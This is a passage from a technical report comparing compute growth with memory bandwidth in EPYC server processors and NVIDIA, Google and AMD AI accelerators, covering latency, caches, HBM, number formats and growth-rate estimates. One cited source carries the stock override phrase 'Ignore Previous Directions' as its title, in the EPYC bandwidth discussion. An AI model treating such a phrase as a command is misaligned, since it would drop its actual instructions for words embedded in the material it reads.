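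More recent authors, including Cho and colleagues, put more weight on pins and signal quality. The two explanations are compatible, since physical difficulties are a large part of why bandwidth is expensive. But the latest EPYC generation suggests that the National Research Council was right about the room for improvement. It supports MRDIMMs, modules in which a buffer chip reads two sets of memory chips at the same time and sends the combined data at twice the speed. With 16 channels at 12,800 million transfers per second, the EPYC 9996 has a peak bandwidth of about 1.6 TB/s, which AMD (2026) says is 2.6 times that of the previous generation. This increase did not require faster memory cells. AMD expects systems to be available from the fourth quarter of 2026.

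### Bandwidth per core and machine balance

The table divides each EPYC's memory bandwidth by its number of cores, and its double-precision peak from the previous section by its memory bandwidth.

| Processor | Cores | Memory | Bandwidth | Per core | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7601 (2017) | 32 | 8 × DDR4-2666 | 171 GB/s | 5.3 GB/s | 3.3 |
| EPYC 9755 (2024) | 128 | 12 × DDR5-6000 | 576 GB/s | 4.5 GB/s | 19.2 |
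| EPYC 9965 (2024) | 192 | 12 × DDR5-6000 | 576 GB/s | 3.0 GB/s | 24.0 |
| EPYC 9996 (2026) | 256 | 16 × DDR5-8000 | 1,024 GB/s | 4.0 GB/s | 20.4 |
| EPYC 9996 (2026) | 256 | 16 × MRDIMM-12800 | 1,638 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s | 12.8 |

Some sources give the 2024 processors' memory bandwidth as 614 GB/s instead of 576. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC 9005 Turin Turns Transcendent Performance with 768 Threads Per Server* reports that the processors launched with support for DDR5-6000, and that AMD planned to approve DDR5-6400 for certain customers. AMD's later data sheet lists DDR5-6400 for every model. The higher speed raises bandwidth by about 7% and lowers the 9755's machine balance to 18.0.

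*Ignore Previous Directions* estimates that EPYC's maximum bandwidth roughly doubled from DDR4 to DDR5, and that bandwidth per core halved in the models with the most cores. Maximum bandwidth rose from 205 GB/s in the best DDR4 models to 461 GB/s in the first DDR5 generation in 2022. The estimate of a doubling is closer for that step than for the whole period from 2017 to 2024, when maximum bandwidth rose 3.4-fold, or 3.6-fold with the faster memory.

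Memory bandwidth per core is 44% lower in the EPYC 9965 than in the EPYC 7601, but only 16% lower in the 9755. Most of the decline came in 2019, when AMD doubled the maximum number of cores to 64 but raised memory bandwidth by only 20%, so bandwidth per core fell from 5.3 to 3.2 GB/s. The 192-core 9965, released in 2024, has about the same bandwidth per core. Kadiyala and Daglis describe bandwidth per core as falling in recent processors with many cores, but among EPYCs the decline is clearer between models of the same generation than from one generation to the next.

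Bandwidth per core also leaves out most of the change, because each core in the EPYC 9755 does four times as many FLOP per cycle as a core in the 7601. Machine balance, which accounts for this, rose 5.8-fold, from 3.3 to 19.2 FLOP per byte. Adding two long vectors moves 24 bytes per addition, so memory bandwidth limits it to 7.1 GFLOP/s on the 7601 (1.3% of peak) and 24 GFLOP/s on the 9755 (0.2% of peak).

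The trend reversed in 2026 for buyers who chose MRDIMMs. With this memory, the EPYC 9996 has a lower machine balance than either of the 2024 models, although its peak FLOP/s is higher. With ordinary DDR5-8000, its balance is about the same as theirs. AMD did not widen the vector hardware in this generation, which made it easier for memory bandwidth to catch up with compute.

### Latency and Little's law

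Even when the bandwidth is there, a processor can use it only if it requests enough data in advance. Little's law, from the theory of queues, gives the amount:

**latency × bandwidth = data in flight**

McCalpin's earlier example, a 2005 AMD Opteron, had a memory latency of 60 nanoseconds and a bandwidth of 6.4 GB/s. Multiplying the two gives 384 bytes, so six 64-byte cache lines had to be in transit at once to use the full bandwidth. A single core could keep eight requests open, so it could do this by itself.

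If latency stays the same and bandwidth grows, the amount of data in flight has to grow with it. In practice, latency went up. McCalpin's *The Multicore Era* (2025) compares two Intel processors:

| | Xeon X5680 (2010) | Xeon Max 9480 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 6 | 56 |
| Bandwidth | 32 GB/s | 307 GB/s |
| Latency | 67 ns | 107 ns |
| Cache lines in flight at full bandwidth | 33.5 | 513 |
| Open requests per core, at most | 10 | 16 |
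| Limit for one core | 9.55 GB/s | 9.57 GB/s |

The last row comes from rearranging Little's law. One core of the 2023 processor can have 16 × 64 = 1,024 bytes in flight, and dividing that by 107 nanoseconds gives 9.57 GB/s. Total bandwidth grew almost tenfold in 13 years, but the limit for a single core stayed the same, so its share of the total fell from 30% to 3%. At least 33 of the 56 cores have to request data to use the full bandwidth, even if fewer could do the arithmetic, and the extra cores use energy.

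The limit applies to requests from the first level of cache. Intel's processors also have second-level prefetchers, which are circuits that predict which data a program will need and request it early. These prefetchers have additional buffers, so a core can exceed the limit. McCalpin found that measured single-core bandwidth on Intel processors roughly doubled from 2010 to 2023. To test the limit, he switched off the prefetchers on an older Xeon. One core reached 7.8 to 8.2 GB/s, compared with a calculated maximum of 11.3 GB/s. On average, it had only 10 requests open out of a possible 12, and each took about 20% longer than expected.

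Much of the latency now comes from the processor rather than the memory. Kadiyala and Daglis report that a memory access on a 128-core EPYC takes 120 nanoseconds when nothing else is using the memory, and that the DRAM accounts for only about 50. McCalpin attributes the rest to features that came with more cores and tighter power limits. A request has to pass through more levels of cache and between parts of the chip that run on different clocks, and the processor has to check that no other core holds a newer copy of the data. Adding cores therefore raises the number of requests a processor can make but can also make each one slower.

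Latency also rises when memory is busy. Cho and colleagues simulated random accesses to a DDR5-4800 channel and found that average latency rose from 40 nanoseconds with no load to about 160 at 60% of peak bandwidth, because requests had to queue. Programs that read long stretches of memory in order do much better. McCalpin finds that, with many cores at work, they typically reach 75–85% of peak bandwidth at best, and this share has held up across processor generations.

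### What caches can do

Caches reduce both problems, because data in a cache arrive quickly and don't use any memory bandwidth. Processors usually have three levels of cache. Each core has its own first level, which holds tens of kilobytes, and its own second level, which holds up to about 2 MB. Groups of cores share the third. AMD has enlarged the third level much faster than it has increased memory bandwidth, from 64 MB in the EPYC 7601 to 512 MB in the 9755. However, the 512 MB is split into 16 separate caches of 32 MB, one for each die that contains cores. The EPYC 9996 has about 1 GB of third-level cache in total, according to StorageReview.

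How much cache a program needs depends on machine balance. To multiply two large matrices, software cuts them into b × b blocks. Multiplying a pair of blocks takes 2b³ FLOP and loads 2b² numbers, or 16b² bytes if the numbers are 64-bit. The arithmetic intensity is therefore b ÷ 8 FLOP per byte, provided the results stay in the cache. To match the EPYC 7601's balance of 3.3, b has to be about 26, and the three blocks (two inputs and one result) take up 17 KB. To match the 9755's balance of 19.2, b has to be about 154, and the blocks take up 566 KB. If every core works on its own blocks, each core needs this much cache.

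The cache that matrix multiplication needs therefore grows with the square of machine balance, so a 5.8-fold rise in balance requires about 34 times as much cache. On a modern server processor, a core's own caches can be large enough for matrix multiplication to still run near peak speed, but the margin shrinks each time arithmetic grows faster than bandwidth. Caches are also getting harder to enlarge, because their memory cells no longer shrink well with new manufacturing processes. AMD sells versions of its 2026 processors with three times as much third-level cache per core, mainly for simulation, large-scale analytics and other work that depends heavily on memory (AMD (2026)).

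Larger caches do little for programs that don't reuse their data, such as vector addition. Programs that read single numbers from scattered places in memory do even worse. If they use only 8 bytes of each 64-byte cache line, they waste seven-eighths of the bandwidth. The National Research Council pointed out in 2005 that programs that can't use the cache speed up only as fast as memory bandwidth grows, and predicted that bandwidth would limit more programs as the gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth widened.

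## What did graphics chips and stacked memory change?

Developers train large AI models on graphics chips (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which handle latency and bandwidth differently from server processors. A GPU hides latency by switching between thousands of threads, and it gets its bandwidth from stacks of memory beside the processor.

According to NVIDIA, the H100 does 67 TFLOP/s of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is about three times the EPYC 9755's 22 TFLOP/s, which is twice the EPYC's double-precision peak. But stacked memory gives the H100 almost six times the memory bandwidth, so its machine balance for this kind of arithmetic is 20 FLOP per byte, about half of the EPYC's 38. When the H100 multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, its tensor cores raise the balance to the 295 calculated earlier, making the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth wider than the EPYC's.

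### Thousands of threads

A core in a server processor uses much of its area to run one thread quickly, with large caches and circuits that reorder instructions and predict which way the program will branch. A GPU core leaves most of this out and uses the area for arithmetic units and registers, the small, very fast storage that holds the numbers a thread is working on.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe two levels of parallelism. Each core runs its own instructions, and within a core one instruction applies to a whole group of threads, 32 of them on NVIDIA's chips. This is much like a vector instruction, except that the threads in a group can take different branches. When they do, the core runs the branches one after another, and some of its units sit idle each time. (NVIDIA calls the individual arithmetic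 units "CUDA cores", so it can advertise thousands of cores for a chip that has 108 in the usual sense.)

An A100 core holds up to 2,048 threads, in 64 groups of 32. Each of its four schedulers handles up to 16 groups and, in every cycle, starts an instruction from one that isn't waiting for data. Switching between groups takes no time because every thread keeps its numbers in registers. If a memory request takes 500 nanoseconds, several times longer than on a server processor, the group that made it waits about 700 cycles at the A100's clock speed. The other 15 groups need only about 47 cycles of work each to keep the scheduler busy during that wait.

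Little's law implies that an A100 must keep about 1 MB of data in flight, or 16,000 blocks of 64 bytes, to sustain 2,039 GB/s at a latency of 500 nanoseconds. The 56-core Xeon in the previous section needed 513 blocks. But the A100 can hold 221,184 threads, so each thread only has to request slightly more than one 4-byte number at a time.

The registers that make this possible add up to about 27 MB on the A100, compared with 40 MB of cache. With all 2,048 threads present, each thread gets only 32 registers. Programs that multiply matrices need more than that, so they run fewer threads and request data well in advance. To support this, NVIDIA added the Tensor Memory Accelerator in 2022 with the H100's generation. It copies blocks of data between main memory and fast memory inside the core while the threads keep computing.

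This copying matters more as bandwidth grows. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 GPU, has 224 cores and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth. If its latency and threads per core match those in the A100 example, each thread needs about 21 bytes in flight instead of 5.

### Tensor cores

Tensor cores first appeared in NVIDIA's V100 in 2017. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, each one multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix every cycle, which takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. Ordinary instructions would have read 192 numbers from registers, three for each multiply-add. The tensor core read only 48, because it used each number in the two input matrices four times, and it needed far fewer instructions. Tensor cores therefore let a designer fit much more arithmetic into a given area and power limit, as long as the program consists of matrix multiplications.

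The V100 had 80 cores, each with eight tensor cores that did 128 FLOP per cycle. It ran at up to 1.53 GHz, so its peak was 80 × 8 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or 125 TFLOP/s. Its predecessor, the P100, had no tensor cores and reached 21 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Each core did 256 FLOP per cycle in the P100, 1,024 in the V100 and 2,048 in the A100. Later tensor cores multiply larger matrices, so they reuse each number more often.

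This reuse happens inside the tensor core, so it reduces reads from registers but not from main memory. The V100 had almost six times the P100's peak FLOP/s but only 23% more memory bandwidth.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of DRAM cells as ordinary server memory, but manufacturers connect them differently. They grind the memory dies thin, stack eight or more on a base die, and run thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits a few millimetres from the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The data wires stay inside the package, so they don't use any of its scarce pins.

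A stack of HBM has 1,024 data wires, 16 times as many as an ordinary memory channel. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles that number, according to NVIDIA. The table breaks down the bandwidth of NVIDIA's GPUs in the same way as that of the server processors earlier. The rate per wire is the total bandwidth divided by the number of wires.

| GPU | Memory | Stacks | Data wires | Rate per wire | Bandwidth |
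|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | HBM2 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.4 Gbit/s | 0.73 TB/s |
| V100 (2017) | HBM2 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.8 Gbit/s | 0.90 TB/s |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | HBM2E | 5 | 5,120 | 3.2 Gbit/s | 2.04 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | HBM3 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 Gbit/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | HBM3E | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 Gbit/s | 8.0 TB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | HBM4 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 Gbit/s | 19.2 TB/s |

The EPYC 9755 has 768 memory data wires running at 6 Gbit/s. Rubin has 21 times as many and runs each about 1.6 times as fast, which gives it 33 times the bandwidth. In the P100, an early GPU with HBM, each wire ran at about half the speed of the DDR4 in servers at the time, so its bandwidth advantage came entirely from having more wires. Since then, the rate per wire has grown 6.6-fold and the number of wires fourfold. The higher rate makes signalling somewhat harder than it was in early HBM.

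Short wires also save energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a floating-point operation. These are order-of-magnitude figures for an older manufacturing process. At 1,300 picojoules per fetch, reading memory at the Rubin GPU's full 19.2 TB/s would take about 3,100 watts. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts per GPU including everything else in the building. A chip with Rubin's bandwidth would therefore be impractical unless each memory access used far less energy.

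Del Sozzo and colleagues also say HBM has very low latency. That is doubtful, because a stack has to open and restore rows of cells like any other DRAM, and its short wires save only a tiny part of the access time.

HBM's main drawbacks are capacity and packaging. The stacks have to sit along the edges of the processor, so only a few fit, and a buyer can't add more later. Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, while a 2024 EPYC can have 6 TB of ordinary memory. Rubin can read all of its memory in 15 milliseconds, while the EPYC would need more than 10 seconds to read all of its own. The processor also needs a lot of area for its side of the interface, and the manufacturer has to join many dies in one package, where one bad connection can ruin all of them. For desktop graphics cards, NVIDIA and other manufacturers use GDDR, a cheaper memory that sits on the circuit board and has far fewer wires. HBM's price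 and scarcity also affect how many AI chips manufacturers can build, which a later section covers.

NVIDIA partly makes up for the limited capacity by pairing every two Rubin GPUs with one Vera processor, which has up to 1.5 TB of ordinary low-power memory. The GPUs can also use that memory, but NVIDIA gives its bandwidth as 1.2 TB/s, about a thirtieth of what the two GPUs get from their own HBM.

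### Machine balance from the P100 to Rubin

The next table uses the manufacturers' published specifications, with Rubin's figures from NVIDIA's current product page. Machine balance is always calculated for 16-bit numbers, so that shorter formats don't affect the comparison. The table also includes two competing chips, Google's seventh-generation TPU (Ironwood) and AMD's MI355X.

| Chip | 16-bit TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s in the shortest floating-point format | Bandwidth | Balance at 16 bits (FLOP per byte) |
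|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 21 (16-bit) | 0.73 TB/s | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.90 TB/s | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 2.04 TB/s | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2 TB/s | 208 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 2,307 | 4,614 (8-bit) | 7.37 TB/s | 313 |
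| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,517 | 10,066 (4-bit) | 8.0 TB/s | 315 |

Machine balance rose tenfold from the P100 to the H100. Almost half of that rise, or about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale, came in the year NVIDIA introduced tensor cores.

The 16-bit balance of compute to memory bandwidth stopped rising after the H100 and was roughly flat in the next generation. The B200's balance is 5% lower than the H100's, but NVIDIA rates the version in its rack systems at 2,500 TFLOP/s, which gives a balance of 313, or 6% higher than the H100's. The balance clearly fell with Rubin, which has four times the H100's 16-bit compute and 5.7 times its bandwidth. The two competing chips have balances close to those of the H100 and B200, so a balance near that level is not unique to NVIDIA.

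A manufacturer can also lower the balance without designing a new processor. NVIDIA's H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, but its newer memory delivers 4.8 TB/s, which lowers the balance to 206.

The fall is much steeper in double precision. NVIDIA gives peaks of 34, 40 and 33 TFLOP/s for the ordinary 64-bit units of its last three generations. Divided by the bandwidths in the table, these come to 10, 5 and 1.7 FLOP per byte. The last figure, for Rubin, is lower than that of the EPYC 7601 from 2017. NVIDIA says that data movement limits scientific programs that don't consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so it includes only enough 64-bit units to use the available bandwidth. Its chips can also run 64-bit matrix multiplications at up to 200 TFLOP/s by combining several passes over shorter numbers on the tensor cores. A chip's balance between compute and bandwidth therefore depends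 partly on which customers its maker chooses to build for, as the National Research Council argued about processors in 2005.

All the FLOP/s in the table are "dense", meaning that the chip does every multiplication. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin, 50,000 TFLOP/s, is a sparse specification for inference (running a trained model), according to NVIDIA's footnotes. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that within each group of four values, the chip keeps two and skips the others, which are near zero. Users have to turn this feature on. The figure to use for training is the dense one, 35,000 TFLOP/s, which is 3.5 times the 10,000 that NVIDIA gives for the previous generation. Using the sparse figure would make the increase look fivefold.

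### Do shorter numbers make the gap worse?

With 4-bit numbers, machine balance looks much worse than the 16-bit column suggests. It is 1,125 FLOP per byte for the B200 and 1,823 for Rubin. But a byte holds two 4-bit numbers and only half of a 16-bit one, so a chip that reads bytes at the same rate receives four times as many numbers. What matters for matrix multiplication is how many operations the chip has to do with each number it loads:

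**FLOP per number = peak FLOP/s × bytes per number ÷ memory bandwidth**

If halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles peak FLOP/s, the result does not change.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 590 | 591 | – |
| B200 | 563 | 563 | 563 |
| Rubin | 417 | 911 | 911 |

On the H100 and B200, using fewer bits per number speeds up arithmetic and data transfers equally. A matrix multiplication program that is compute-bound with 16-bit numbers, meaning that arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed, therefore stays compute-bound with shorter ones, provided all the data it moves is shortened too.

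This is also a reason to be cautious about claims of very fast GPU progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular estimate named after NVIDIA's chief executive, because it compares 16-bit speeds of older chips with 4-bit speeds of newer ones. The resulting growth rate is nearly double their own estimate. They add that such gains can't continue, and numbers indeed can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

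Rubin breaks the pattern because going from 16 to 8 bits raises its peak 4.4-fold, from 4,000 to 17,500 TFLOP/s. The numbers are only half as long, so the chip has to do more than twice as much work with each one to reach that peak. NVIDIA used the additional area mostly for short formats and raised 16-bit speed much less. It expects Rubin to train a 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter of the GPUs that the previous generation needs. That fourfold gain requires short formats, because the 16-bit peak rose only 1.6-fold over the rack version of the previous generation.

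In the previous section's block calculation, the FLOP per number loaded equal the width of the blocks. To keep up with Rubin's tensor cores, the blocks have to be about 417 numbers wide in 16-bit arithmetic and 911 wide in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The chip usually adds up the results in 32 bits whatever the length of the inputs, so switching from 16-bit to shorter inputs increases the block of results from 0.7 MB to 3.3 MB.

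The other reason the argument can fail is that some values stay in longer formats. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up an average of 4.5 bits. Some values also lose too much accuracy in a short format. Patel and Singh report that in language models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few intermediate results are often around a hundred times larger than the typical ones. One method, LLM.int8(), computes these in 16 bits and the rest in 8.

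Suppose a computation moves a billion 16-bit numbers, or 2 GB. If a developer shortens 90% of them to 4 bits, the total falls by a factor of 3.1, to 0.65 GB. Arithmetic on the shortened numbers becomes four times faster on a B200 and almost nine times faster on Rubin, so a computation that was barely compute-bound would now be limited by memory bandwidth. Developers often keep the data for the weight update in 32 bits, in which case shorter numbers elsewhere don't speed up the update at all.

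Short formats can also help memory more than arithmetic. Patel and Singh describe methods such as GPTQ, which compress only the weights of a finished model, to three or four bits each. The chip can load the compressed weights, then expand them and calculate in 16 bits. The arithmetic is no faster, but the chip moves only about a quarter as much weight data as it would with 16-bit weights. This helps when generating text, because loading the weights often takes most of the time.

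### NVIDIA lowers Rubin's bandwidth

NVIDIA changed Rubin's memory bandwidth several times before customers received the chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave 13 TB/s in 2025 and about 22 TB/s in January 2026, and attributes the increase to competition from AMD's upcoming MI455X. (The second figure is about 70% higher than the first, which doesn't match the 10% in the headline.) NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin also lists up to 22 TB/s.

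In October 2026 NVIDIA lowered the figure, and Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had edited the specifications quietly. Its product page now lists 19.2 TB/s per GPU and 1,400 TB/s for a rack of 72. The rack figure was previously 1,580 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The links between GPUs also became slower, but the 4-bit peaks, 50,000 TFLOP/s sparse and 35,000 dense, are the same on NVIDIA's old and new pages.

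According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), NVIDIA said the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. It also said outside testers had already used the production specifications, so their published results still stand. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* attributes the reduction to memory suppliers' trouble reaching 22 TB/s. That explanation fits the data rates involved. Across 16,384 wires, 22 TB/s requires 10.7 Gbit/s per wire and 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4 Gbit/s, both above the HBM4 standard's maximum of 8 Gbit/s.

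The 12.7% cut in Rubin's memory bandwidth raises its machine balance from 182 to 208 FLOP per byte with 16-bit numbers and from 1,591 to 1,823 with 4-bit ones. Work that is entirely memory-bound runs 12.7% slower than the old figure implied. Bandwidth is still 2.4 times the B200's, because the interface is twice as wide and each wire is 1.2 times as fast. It is also almost 50% above the 2025 figure of 13 TB/s, so the revision is a setback only relative to the most ambitious target.

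The smaller server with eight Rubin GPUs lost more bandwidth per GPU than the rack. Its total fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, which leaves about 16 TB/s per GPU. TecStudio also lists slightly lower training speeds, including a drop from 280,000 to 270,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. This drop presumably applies to the eight-GPU server, since 280,000 is eight times the 35,000 of a single GPU. If so, the server's balance with 4-bit numbers rose by about 30%, twice as much as the rack's.

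### Moving the memory controller into the stack

NVIDIA is also changing HBM itself. Its custom version, NVHBM, moves the memory controller into the base die at the bottom of the stack and narrows the connection to the processor. The controller, which normally sits on the processor, decides when to open each row of memory cells and in what order to serve requests. NVIDIA says the new design shrinks the interface and its supporting circuits on the processor by up to 67%. Compared with standard HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, it promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack and 15% lower memory power.

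NVIDIA calculates that reducing the power used by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would make room for 15,000 more accelerators in a one-gigawatt data center with 2,000-watt chips. Such a data center could power 500,000 of these chips, so the saving is about 3% of total power. If this comes from a 15% cut in HBM's power use, HBM uses roughly a fifth of that total, or 400 watts per chip.

NVHBM may still leave machine balance almost unchanged. The smaller interface leaves up to 25% more area for compute, or 30% by another figure on the same page. If a designer fills 25% more area with tensor cores and peak FLOP/s rises in proportion, the balance changes by a factor of 1.25 ÷ 1.30, or 0.96. With 30% more area, it doesn't change at all. A designer who wants a lower balance would have to use the space for something else, such as cache.

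These are NVIDIA's own projections, and they compare its memory with HBM4E. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that HBM4E is still being sampled and is expected to launch in 2027. Amazon's chip designer, Annapurna Labs, is the only customer NVIDIA has named, and it has not said which chip will use the memory. NVIDIA plans to use the same technology in its own future GPUs.

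## How fast is the gap widening?

The main estimates of how fast compute has outgrown memory bandwidth imply that machine balance rises by 14% to 37% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would multiply it by 3.7 and the higher rate by 23. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different chips and number formats.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

Some sources give growth per year, others a factor every two years or a doubling time. A factor of f every two years is √f per year, so the 3.0 and 1.6 that Gholami and colleagues found become 1.73 and 1.26, or growth of 73% and 26% a year. Doubling every T years is a factor of 2^(1/T) per year. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), peak speed with 32-bit numbers doubles every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, which is 35% and 18% a year. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI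 models and hardware.)

Because machine balance is a ratio, its growth comes from dividing the two growth factors:

**growth of machine balance = (1 + growth of compute) ÷ (1 + growth of bandwidth) − 1**

By Epoch AI's figures, the gap is widening by 1.352 ÷ 1.184 − 1, or 14% a year. Subtracting 18% from 35% would give 17%, which is too high.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. On average, speed grew about 55% a year and bandwidth about 33%.

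| Estimate | What it covers | Compute | Memory bandwidth | Machine balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCalpin (2021) | Processors in scientific computers | 50–60% | 23% | 22–30% |
| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware over 20 years | 73% | 26% | 37% |
| Epoch AI | 47 AI chips, 2010–2023, 32-bit | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| Ma and Patterson | NVIDIA GPUs, 2012–2022, 64-bit | 55% | 33% | 17% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA's best GPU of each year, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 68.7% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
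| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025, 16-bit | 62.3% | 22.6% | 32.5% |

All the estimates show the gap widening over the periods they cover. Even if compute grew at the low end of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges and bandwidth at the high end, machine balance would rise by about 6% a year. All these rates are for a single chip. The total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grows much faster, by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year according to Epoch AI, because manufacturers also sell more chips.

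### Number formats and tensor cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to each quantity, and they did it separately for several number formats. Their results for the full set of GPUs show how much the format matters:

| Peak speed used | Growth of machine balance per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, counting sparsity | 40.8% |
| 16-bit | 32.5% |
| 32-bit | 23.5% |
| 64-bit, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 10.6% |
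| 64-bit, GPUs with few 64-bit units | −0.1% |

The first three rows use the same chips with the same memory, so they differ only in how the arithmetic is counted.

The number format can change even within a row. NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. From 2020 on, their 32-bit figures are for tensor cores, which work with a 19-bit format. The switch from 32 to 16 bits also doubles how many numbers the same bandwidth can deliver. Spread over 18 years, this doubling amounts to about 4% a year, so the FLOP per number loaded grew by roughly 27% a year instead of 32.5%.

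Epoch AI leaves tensor cores out of its trend because it had data on only seven or eight chips for each tensor format. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, a later Epoch AI estimate by Rahman, similarly puts growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year and counts tensor cores as an additional improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that a trend should cover both tensor cores and ordinary units, because they compete for the same area on a chip and a designer can give up one to get more of the other.

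A rough calculation suggests that tensor cores explain most of the difference between the two sets of results. Epoch AI finds that AI chips are on average about eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Spread over the 13 years of its data, an eightfold gain adds 17% a year. With that included, compute grows by 59% a year and machine balance by 34%, close to the 62.3% and 32.5% for all of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs.

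Del Sozzo and colleagues also blame Epoch AI's wider mix of devices, but that probably matters less. Epoch AI ran the same analysis on 1,948 GPUs that developers mostly don't use for AI, and found that compute doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 3.64 years. Machine balance therefore rose by 12% a year, compared with 14% for the AI chips.

### Which chips, and since when

Gholami and colleagues give the highest estimate and start from the earliest date. They found that over 20 years, compute rose 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold. They express compute relative to the R10000, a 1990s processor that researchers used when reporting the resources needed to train LeNet-5, an early neural network. The choice of reference doesn't affect the growth rate, because it divides every value by the same number. But the series begins with a general-purpose processor and ends with AI chips,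 so the growth includes the effect of switching from one kind of chip to the other. The bandwidth figures are for successive generations of memory technology, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth is not the machine balance of any particular computer.

They credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in speed. If their data include that increase, as seems likely for recent AI chips, it accounts for about 12% annual growth over two decades. Without it, compute would have grown by 54% a year and machine balance by 22%, both within McCalpin's range.

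The end date also matters, because Ma and Patterson's decade ends in 2022, when, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing, but it has shrunk since the H100 for NVIDIA's ordinary 64-bit units. Their prediction is more likely to hold for the shorter number formats that AI uses.

For the best GPU of each year, compute and bandwidth both grow faster than in the full set, but machine balance grows slightly more slowly. The best GPUs also have the best memory, while the full set includes many cheaper models with GDDR, whose bandwidth has grown more slowly than that of HBM.

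### Peak and measured bandwidth

All the estimates in the first table use peak bandwidth. In a 2016 talk, McCalpin also fitted a trend to bandwidth measured with his STREAM benchmark on machines going back to 1990. He found that machine balance rose by only 14.2% a year, doubling every 5.2 years. The talk already listed the growth rates he repeated in 2021, so the 2021 figures are best read as a summary of the years before 2016.

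Part of the difference is that manufacturers' peak figures have become more realistic since the 1990s, so measured bandwidth has grown faster than peak bandwidth.

That can't be the whole explanation, because McCalpin's latency trend, which doesn't involve bandwidth, is also lower than his component rates imply. If peak FLOP/s grows by at least 50% a year and latency by 4%, the number of operations a processor could do during one memory access should grow by at least 56% a year, but his fitted rate is 24.5%. Compute probably grew more slowly across his full set of machines than the 50–60% a year he gives for processors.

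McCalpin also gives an example from a real program, the weather model WRF. On a computer from late 2006, WRF spent 32% of its time on memory, compared with 70% on a 12-core Intel Haswell processor from 2014. The ratio of memory time to all other time rose about fivefold, or 22% a year over eight years.

### Which estimate to use

The 16-bit trend for each year's top GPU, 30% a year, best fits the training of large models, because developers mostly train on top chips and do the matrix multiplications on tensor cores. The rate for all 102 GPUs better suits a data center with a mix of GPUs. Epoch AI's 14% applies to work that can't use tensor cores, and it also better measures how ordinary arithmetic units have improved.

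McCalpin's estimate of 22–30% a year is the most suitable for server processors. Machine balance in AMD's EPYC line rose at a similar rate, by 29% a year from the 7601 in 2017 to the 9755 in 2024. The estimate by Gholami and colleagues is useful for the history of AI hardware since the 1990s, but it is a poor basis for forecasts because it includes the switch from ordinary processors to AI chips, which developers can only make once.

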